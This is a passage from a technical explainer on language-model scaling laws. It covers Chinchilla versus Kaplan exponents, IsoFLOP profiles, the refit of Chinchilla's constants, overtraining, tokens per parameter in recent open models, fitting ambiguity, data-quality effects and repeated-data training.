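All three methods give a lower exponent for N than the 2020 value of 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model is about three times larger and trains on about three times as many tokens, whereas under the 2020 recipe it would be five times larger and train on twice as many. The envelope and the IsoFLOP profiles both give 19 to 27 tokens per parameter for every model size they project, up to a trillion parameters. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these results, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it.

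The parametric fit diverges from the other two as models grow. Its estimate of the optimal ratio rises from 27 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters to 94 at 1 trillion. Its percentile range is also implausibly narrow, about one-seventieth as wide as the IsoFLOP range, although both come from much the same runs.

### The balance at the optimum

The parametric law has the advantage that its optimum can be worked out by hand. A fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, since C = 6ND, so a model that is 1% larger must train on 1% fewer tokens. The change lowers the model term by 1% of αA/N^α and raises the data term by 1% of βB/D^β. If the two amounts differ, moving compute towards the larger one reduces the loss. At the best split they are equal:

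αA / N^α = βB / D^β

This is also the boundary in the percentage test. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the best size for any budget:

1. αA / N^α = βB × (6N / C)^β
2. N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C / 6)^β
3. N = G × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens is then D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)). With the published constants, G is 1.34 and the exponents are 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D. These differ slightly from the paper's 0.46 and 0.54 because the published α and β are rounded. D has the larger exponent because the data term shrinks more slowly than the model term, so tokens must grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance. If α and β were equal, N and D would both grow as the square root of compute.

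Along the frontier, the model term is 45% of the reducible loss and the data term is 55%. Both fall as C^−0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. In the 2020 law for steps, by contrast, the loss added by finite training was only a tenth of the model term at the optimum, which is why that law led to large models and short training runs.

### Reading an IsoFLOP profile

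The published constants give the following points on the profile for 10^21 FLOP. Gains are in thousandths of a nat.

| Model size (N) | Tokens processed (D) | Tokens per parameter | Loss (nats) | Gain from 1% more parameters | Gain from 1% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 556 billion | 1,850 | 2.434 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 1.8 billion | 93 billion | 51 | 2.329 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 1.7 | 2.416 | 0.55 | 1.58 |

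Runs on the left of the valley have too few parameters. The 0.3-billion-parameter model has processed so much text that 1% more parameters would reduce the loss three times as much as 1% more tokens. Runs on the right have too few tokens, and for the 10-billion-parameter model the ratio is reversed. At the bottom, trading parameters for tokens, or tokens for parameters, doesn't reduce the loss, so only a larger budget can. The compute-optimal frontier is the line through the minima of successive profiles, and runs on it are compute-limited.

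A model that is short of tokens here is undertrained, but distinct text has not run out, because each run makes a single pass over part of a larger supply.

At a fixed compute budget, the best model size is hard to locate because the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its minimum. At 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicts that a 2.8-billion-parameter model has a loss only 0.006 nats above the minimum, well within the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs. Fitting a parabola to many runs is therefore more reliable than picking the single lowest point, though the fitted minimum is still uncertain. The formula also implies that the curve becomes flatter as compute grows, because its curvature is proportional to the reducible loss at the optimum.

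Meta's researchers observed this flattening in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found that the best number of tokens grew as C^0.53. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times their largest budget, they projected an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The model they built has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. They reasoned that the exact split was unimportant because loss changes little near the optimum. But such a long extrapolation is sensitive to small changes in the fit. The rounded constants printed in the paper give only about 10.5 trillion tokens for the same budget, and rounding explains just part of the gap.

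Other IsoFLOP studies show that the optimum of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to one kind of model and training. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of generating one token at a time. Its exponents, 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D, match those from 2022, but its optimal ratio is much higher. For the compute used to train LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens, it projects an optimum of 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a higher optimal ratio for transformers than for xLSTM, a recurrent design whose compute grows only linearly with text length. It also reports that the ratio falls as models grow.

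The amount of text in a given number of tokens also depends on the tokenizer. Meta's tokenizer for Llama 3 averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's, so 20 tokens per parameter is 24% more text with the newer tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) therefore measures data in bytes per parameter, and finds that the best amount of text per token falls as the compute budget grows.

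### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind had spent about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP on Gopher. The three methods gave an optimal size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end, partly for computational convenience, and trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher has four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens.

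| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |

Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of the Pile, a collection that ranges from court opinions to film subtitles. It did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 4 of the BIG-bench tasks. The parametric law also gives the lower loss for Chinchilla, because going from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the model term by 0.031 nats but lowers the data term by 0.088.

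Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and number of training tokens. It used the AdamW optimizer instead of Adam, kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters, and had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the changes to the optimizer and precision alone clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that Chinchilla's training text, about four times as much as Gopher's, may have contained more of the test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on text prediction.

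A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of how compute is divided between model size and tokens. At 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 laws give an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives about 2.9 billion. The experiment compared models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and width-to-depth ratio, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Both experiments show that the 2020 laws made models too large, but neither locates the size that minimizes loss. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model might have beaten Gopher just as clearly.

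### A diagnosis of four models

When N and D are known, the balance condition identifies the scarcer resource as the one with the larger weighted term. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is 4,868, so the model term A/N^α is 0.0835, or 0.0284 when weighted by α. D^0.28 is 2,517, so the data term B/D^β is 0.163, or 0.0457 when weighted by β. The weighted data term is larger, so data is the scarcer resource for Chinchilla.

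| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | αA/N^α | βB/D^β | Short of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.021 | 0.070 | tokens |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.018 | 0.070 | tokens |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.028 | 0.046 | tokens |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.059 | 0.024 | parameters |

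Training on 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss of GPT-3 and Gopher three to four times as much as adding 1% more parameters. Llama 3 8B would instead gain more from added parameters. According to the formula, doubling its parameters would lower its loss by 0.037 nats, while doubling its 15 trillion training tokens would lower it by 0.015.

Chinchilla's case suggests that the formula's constants may be unreliable. DeepMind sized the model to be compute-optimal, but according to the formula, a small percentage increase in tokens would reduce its loss 1.6 times as much as the same percentage increase in parameters. For Chinchilla's compute, the formula gives an optimum of 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. The envelope and the IsoFLOP profiles, fitted to overlapping sets of runs, give an optimum close to Chinchilla's actual parameter and token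 counts.

Rounding explains part of the gap. The printed constants give a compute-optimal token count of 44 billion for a 1-billion-parameter model, but the paper's own table, presumably calculated with more decimal places, lists 27 billion. The table still lists 4.1 trillion tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model, so rounding cannot explain all of it. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the curvature of the frontier combined with the low weight on small runs. Later refits of the law produced different constants.

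The other three diagnoses do not depend on this dispute. GPT-3 and Gopher, with 1.7 and 1.1 tokens per parameter, fall far below the optimum given by any of the three methods. Llama 3 8B lies far above it, and constants that lower the optimum towards 20 tokens per parameter increase the model's shortage of parameters. The values for GPT-3 and Llama 3 are rough because the constants are specific to DeepMind's text and tokenizer.

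### Deliberate overtraining

Meta deliberately made Llama 3 8B model-limited by giving it fewer parameters than is compute-optimal for its training budget, a practice known as overtraining. The compute-optimal split doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training, which is about 2N FLOP for every token processed or generated, so a smaller model trained past the optimum can use less compute overall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's smaller models, trained this way, outperform compute-optimal models that take the same compute to run.

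Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. By a rough estimate from the published constants, a compute-optimal run with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with half the compute. The 8B model uses about 36 billion fewer FLOP per token, which offsets its extra training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use. The estimate probably understates the extra training compute, because the constants favor small models.

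Hoffmann and colleagues had not tested their laws far from the optimum. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, did so with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, embeddings included. They trained on three collections of web text at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, never repeating data. They assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the law in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

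L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are constants proportional to A and B. At any fixed ratio, the reducible loss is then a power law in compute with the same exponent, and a different ratio only shifts the line up or down. The measurements showed this pattern of parallel lines for ratios between 20 and 640. A family of overtrained models thus keeps improving at the usual rate if the models grow along with the data. The loss levels off only when N stays fixed.

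Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. They then predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used 300 times as much compute as the five together. The error was 0.7%, the same as for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which is close to compute-optimal.

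Runs at 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter gave points roughly on the frontier, but runs at 5 fell off the trend. Gadre and colleagues concluded that the best ratio may be a range. The formula explains this, because the reducible loss rises by a factor of (r^η + r^−η)/2 when M is r times its best value and compute stays the same. With η at about 0.155, half the average of the 2022 exponents, the reducible loss rises by 2% when the ratio is four times too high and by 15% when it is 32 times too high.

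Benchmark results were less predictable. A second formula, which models the average error on 17 tasks as an exponential function of loss, predicted the overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model's result to within 3.6%. Predictions for single tasks were often poor. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the prediction error on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 26% to 82% depending on the training text. The study also stops at 640 tokens per parameter, about a third of the ratio for Llama 3 8B, and Gadre and colleagues did not know whether Meta had repeated data to reach 15 trillion tokens.

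Repeated sampling strengthens the case for small models. A model that may try a problem k times, and succeeds if any attempt is correct, can afford more attempts if each is cheaper. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added a term G/k^γ to the 2022 law and fixed the compute for all attempts at C_inf = 2Nk. A larger model then gets fewer attempts, and the balance condition gains a term:

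αA / N^α = βB / D^β + γG / k^γ

The model term must now be larger at the optimum, which means a smaller model trained on more tokens. In fits to 106 models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the best ratio was far above 20 tokens per parameter. A second approach, which modelled accuracy directly, led to the same conclusion. Roberts and colleagues then trained heavily overtrained models and found they consistently beat the compute-optimal ones across a range of inference budgets. Their eight tasks were simple enough for very small models, so it is uncertain how large the shift is for hard problems.

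### Tokens per parameter in recent open models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have steadily increased the amount of training data relative to model size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year between 2022 and August 2025, when the ratio for recent models was about 20 times the 2022 optimum.

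Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so training compute is about 6 × D × the active parameters, while the total parameter count can be ten or thirty times the active count. The table gives both ratios. The figures for Kimi K2 and EXAONE 4.0 come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, those for Qwen3 from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), and those for Mellum 2 from *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the newest of the five models.

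| Model | Tokens processed | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025, dense) | 14 trillion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 438 | 438 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 16 | 484 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 36 trillion | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 1,180 | 10,900 |
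| Mellum 2 (May 2026) | 10.6 trillion | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 880 | 4,240 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 45 trillion | 552 billion | 16 billion | 82 | 2,800 |

DeepSeek's tokens include both images and text. Its model activates 16 billion parameters when generating output and 8 billion when processing a prompt. The total excludes 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory.

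EXAONE 4.0 is dense, and at 438 tokens per parameter it has too few parameters for its training compute by any of the 2022 estimates. For the mixture-of-experts models, the answer depends on which parameters count as N. Kimi K2 looks slightly undertrained if N is its total parameter count, but heavily overtrained if N includes only the active parameters. The 2022 constants cannot determine which is right, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them only to dense models. An IsoFLOP study of the same architecture could, if it varied total and active parameters separately.

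## How a fitted law can misidentify the limiting resource

Whether a run looks short of parameters or short of tokens depends on the constants in the fitted law, and those constants can be wrong. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The fit in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gives a larger optimal model for the same compute, which makes Gopher short of parameters. All three methods in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) give a model several times smaller, trained on more tokens. The optimal model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 in the 2020 paper and roughly as C^0.5 in the 2022 paper.

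### Why the 2020 and 2022 exponents differ

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy with the 2020 result to mismatched learning-rate schedules, but they showed only that a mismatch raises the final loss, not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one choice after another. Their more than 900 training runs covered 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Except in the first row below, their parameter count N excludes the input embeddings but includes the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token.

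| Set-up | Exponent for N on OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N on RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

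Each row includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate. The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues obtained that figure after adjusting for batch size, and their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of both model size and compute, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the embeddings. In the reproduction, this omission understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%, which steepens the fitted line. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that 1,000 times the compute makes the best model 32 times larger. If the count misses 90% of the smallest model's size and compute but only 10% of the largest's, size appears to grow 285-fold while compute appears to grow 9,000-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.62. The omission also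 makes small models appear to use less compute than they do, which shifts the apparent optimum at small budgets towards even smaller models and raises the exponent further.

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up it lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, about as long as the best small-budget runs lasted in total. Small budgets therefore favoured very small models, because these could process enough tokens to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

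The fixed batch size of 524,288 tokens also hurt results at small compute budgets, because the best models at those budgets trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the loss substantially but moved the exponent by only 0.03. The last row reaches 0.50 with no decay, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation accounts for little of the gap. On RefinedWeb, the exponent falls by 0.34 in total. Counting the output layer produces 38% of that drop, and shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer produce 31% each. These shares depend on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuning but restored the other two errors, the exponent was 0.72, close to the published 0.73. The published figure already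 included a correction for batch size, so the output layer and the warmup can explain nearly all of the gap between it and 0.5.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation by working in the opposite direction. They took the 2022 law as true and calculated what an experimenter would have found by counting parameters as in 2020. Embedding parameters grow in proportion to a model's width, and the rest grow as the cube of the width if the model keeps its proportions. Total size is therefore

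N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, roughly the 2020 range, and fitted a power law to the lowest loss at each budget. The exponent for N came out at 0.74. For much larger models, the same formula returns to the 2022 exponent. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

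Pearce and Song and Porian and colleagues agree that counting matters and that learning-rate decay hardly does. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to counting, while Porian and colleagues also need the warmup to explain it. Porian and colleagues point out that the other paper missed the warmup problem and that its training runs used about a thousandth of the compute. The ranges of model size may also explain part of the disagreement, because Pearce and Song's simulation extends down to models that are almost entirely embeddings, whereas the smallest model in Porian and colleagues' reproduction has 5 million parameters.

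Li and colleagues refit the law using the runs of Porian and colleagues, and their results complicate both accounts. Leaving embeddings out of N changed the law substantially, while leaving them out of C barely changed it. The correction in the table changes both N and C at once, so it does not separate their effects.

### The refit of Chinchilla's third method

The 2022 parametric fit suggested that Chinchilla was trained on too few tokens, but the other two methods did not. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the formula.

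They found two mistakes in the work of Hoffmann and colleagues. The fitting program averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. The original team confirmed this. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. This rounding alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

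| Constant | 2022 fit, before rounding | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for N | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval, roughly 0.49 to 0.54, is consistent with the other two methods.

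With the new constants, the diagnosis of the four models from the previous section becomes:

| Model | αA/N^α, printed constants | βB/D^β, printed constants | αA/N^α, refit | βB/D^β, refit | Short of, by the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.021 | 0.070 | 0.021 | 0.048 | tokens |
| Gopher | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.048 | tokens |
| Chinchilla | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.028 | neither |
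| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.012 | parameters |

Under the refit, Chinchilla's parameter and data terms differ by only 3%. The optimum for its compute is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is almost exactly what DeepMind trained. The apparent shortage of tokens came from the fitting errors. The other three diagnoses are unchanged, and Llama 3 8B looks even more clearly short of parameters.

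The refit also has weaknesses. The colour scale gives each loss only to within about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar compute. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, so the law is untested at the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far errors in the parameter counts could distort the result. The published counts differ from those implied by the published model shapes by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%, but refitting with either set still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the best ratio changed but stayed constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number distorted the result more, because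 it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. Subtracting about 40 million from every count lowered α to 0.20, and adding the same number raised it to 0.48. With β at 0.37, those values put the exponent for N at 0.65 and 0.43. The subtraction resembles leaving out embeddings, and it moves the exponent toward the 2020 result.

The 2020 errors follow the same pattern. The missing output layer, the long warmup and the oversized batch all distort small runs more than large ones, so they change the slope of the fitted line.

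### Different laws that fit the same runs

Even with accurate inputs, more than one law may fit the same set of runs. A curve with a lower floor E and a slower decline (a smaller exponent β) looks much like one with a higher floor and a faster decline. The table shows three laws of the form L = E + B/D^β for very large models. The middle one has the constants printed in 2022, and the other two agree with it at 10 and 100 billion tokens.

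| E | β | Loss at 10 billion tokens | Loss at 32 billion | Loss at 100 billion | Predicted loss at 10 trillion | β × reducible loss at 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.20 | 2.341 | 2.169 | 2.032 | 1.71 | 0.042 |
| 1.69 | 0.28 | 2.341 | 2.162 | 2.032 | 1.78 | 0.026 |
| 1.80 | 0.37 | 2.341 | 2.154 | 2.032 | 1.84 | 0.016 |

Within the range of the runs, the losses predicted by the first and third laws differ from the second law's by less than 0.01 nats, well within the variation between repeated runs. But at 10 trillion tokens, the first and third laws imply different limiting resources. The weighted model term for 70 billion parameters is 0.028, so a model of that size would be short of tokens under the first law and short of parameters under the third.

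A wider range of scales separates the three predictions. At 1 billion tokens the predicted losses are 2.83, 2.93 and 3.06, so one more small run would almost be enough to tell them apart. But poor warmup, batch size and parameter counts distort the smallest runs most, so adding smaller runs only helps if the experimenter tunes them well.

Real experiments leave similar ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and those for Llama 3, and searched each set for laws that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. When these laws were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, since the standard procedure's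 error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better fitting would not remove all of it, because in a simulated example, the estimates from two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. These figures compare the extremes among well-fitting laws, and most of the others may be closer together.

The choice of runs can also determine the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues fitted the 2022 formula to subsets of three collections of runs. The estimated best ratio at large budgets was below 18 when they used only runs at or below 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they used only runs at or above 22. Dropping models larger than about 100 million parameters also changed the ratio considerably, as did using one learning rate for all model sizes.

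Checkpoints from the middle of a run provide extra points without extra training, but their loss is too high if the learning rate has not yet decayed. A fit that takes its low-token points from such checkpoints will overstate the benefit of training on more tokens. When Li and colleagues added mid-training checkpoints to their own data, the fits moved closer to the 2022 law and were sometimes more stable, but the effect was unreliable. The results of Porian and colleagues suggest that using mid-training checkpoints distorts the predicted loss more than the exponent.

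### The shape of the formula and of the IsoFLOP curve

The 2022 formula adds a model term to a data term, so it implies that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and found that extra tokens helped larger models more. The additive law was accurate in the middle of the grid but wrong by several percent in the corners, where N and D were most out of proportion and the runs were clearly short of tokens or of parameters.

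They proposed adding one exponent, k:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

Setting k to 1 gives the 2022 formula. Any other value makes the benefit of tokens depend on model size, as in the 2020 joint law. On a second grid of 134 runs, the average error for three much larger held-out runs fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the first grid, the error for the most distant runs fell only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

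The balance condition has the same form under the new law, because k multiplies the gains from parameters and tokens by the same factor. But fitting k as a free parameter changes the fitted values of A, B, α and β. The best ratios under the two formulas therefore diverge, and they differ by a factor of about 100 at the compute of frontier models. Videau and colleagues found that the new formula's ratio matched the measured optima more closely.

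IsoFLOP profiles avoid choosing a formula for the whole loss surface, but they assume that each valley is a parabola. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this assumption biases the result even without noise. When α and β differ, one side of the valley is steeper, so the parabola's minimum is not at the true minimum. If the tested sizes always cover the same range around the true optimum, the percentage error is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but the estimated best size is slightly off. With the 2022 constants, the error in tokens is at most about 5%. The bias is worse if the tested sizes are off-centre by an amount that changes with the budget, because the exponent is then wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of such drift in the published profiles for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

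The effect may have been large for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off Meta's published figure and fitted them both with parabolas and with the loss formula directly. At the compute of the 405-billion-parameter model, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. The direct fit implies an optimum of roughly 10 trillion tokens and 600 billion parameters, which would make the largest Llama 3 model somewhat short of parameters. Because loss changes little near the optimum, they estimated the wasted compute at only 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million. After they removed badly centred and nearly flat profiles, the two methods agreed.

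### How data quality changes the fitted law

Each of these laws describes training on a particular kind of text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the laws depend on the kind of text used. They built 23 datasets from the web archive Common Crawl, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite the text, some of them mixed with unaltered text. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate law for each dataset.

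All the constants, including the exponents, changed with the training text. The exponent for the best model size was 0.48 for text that had passed only a first quality filter, and between 0.30 and 0.34 after further filtering. At the compute used to train Llama 3's largest model, the best number of parameters differed between datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the ratio of the two by up to 182. If these fits are right, a run with the same N and D could be short of tokens on one dataset and short of parameters on another.

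The fitted curves also cross, so the dataset with the lowest loss at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, but the fitted laws imply that it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100.

These large effects may be unreliable, because the floors in the fits look implausible. For five of the filtered datasets, E lies between 0.05 and 0.50 nats and β between 0.16 and 0.23. In the same study, the unaltered web text from the rewriting experiments has an E of 1.42 and a β of 0.32. The table of three laws above shows the same trade-off, with a low floor paired with a low exponent, so some of the differences may arise because the runs did not determine the constants precisely. Ardalani and colleagues argue that the shifts are systematic, because the curves for successive filters stay separate across many test sets.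 However, rankings of all 14 filtered datasets by any one constant were only moderately consistent between test sets, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46. The rankings of the nine rewritten datasets were more consistent, at 0.54 to 0.91.

Earlier, in 2024, DeepSeek's researchers had reached the opposite conclusion about the best ratio, reporting that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. They found an exponent for N of 0.58 on OpenWebText2, while Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same text. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained on repeated data, since the collection holds only about 30 billion tokens. If so, the effect attributed to text quality was partly due to a shortage of distinct text.

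### Checks on a diagnosis

Published work often leaves out what a reader needs to check a fit. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 28 describe how they fitted the curve and 19 provide analysis code. Only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters. A claim about the limiting resource is more credible if the experimenters did the following:

- They tuned the learning rate, batch size and warmup at each scale, and counted the output layer in both model size and compute.
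- They compared completed runs, or used one constant learning rate throughout, and did not mix the two.
- They included runs on both sides of the optimum at every budget, with some clearly short of tokens and some clearly short of parameters.
- They repeated the diagnosis with other laws that fit about as well, including ones with a different floor or a different formula, and the same resource came out as the limit.
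- They used the same text and tokenizer as the run in question.
- They predicted the loss of larger runs before training them. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in an open series called Delphi, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. Since this run was close to compute-optimal, its success says little about lopsided ones, and Delphi is among the four sets of runs for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different laws. A stronger test would also predict a large run far from the optimum.
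- For a claim that distinct text is the limit, they varied U separately from D.

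## The data-limited regime: training repeatedly on a fixed stock of text

In a single-pass run, the number of unique tokens, U, equals the total number of tokens processed, D, so such runs cannot separate the effects of the two. The evidence on data limits therefore comes from runs that repeat text, either by adding passes over a fixed stock or by shrinking the stock at fixed compute.

The later laws in this section all start from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025, first released in 2023). They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on web text from C4, for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 passes. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, so runs differed in the amount of text but not its kind. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues, they did not stop runs early, because they wanted to observe overfitting.

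Under the 2022 laws, the recommended model for a single pass over U = 100 million tokens has about 7 million parameters. That model reached a loss of 8.10 nats. The best of 93 models trained on the same text reached 3.72, with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes. With 1.5 billion distinct tokens, the single-pass model reached 4.36 and the best model reached 2.86. The gap at 100 million tokens exaggerates the value of repetition, because such a short single-pass run also leaves the model badly undertrained. Its predicted loss is about 6.0 nats using the constants printed by Hoffmann and colleagues.

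Muennighoff and colleagues found that, with compute fixed, training for up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text. The returns from additional passes then fell quickly. For a model with 4.2 billion parameters and 12 billion distinct training tokens, they judged repetition beyond 40 passes worthless.

### Effective tokens

To turn these results into a law, they replaced D in the 2022 formula with a number of effective tokens:

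D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of passes after the first, or D/U − 1, and R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula from the assumption that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The total value of the passes is then a geometric sum, which the exponential approximates closely. With R* at 15.4, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

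| Passes over the text | Effective tokens | Value of one more repeated token, relative to a fresh one |
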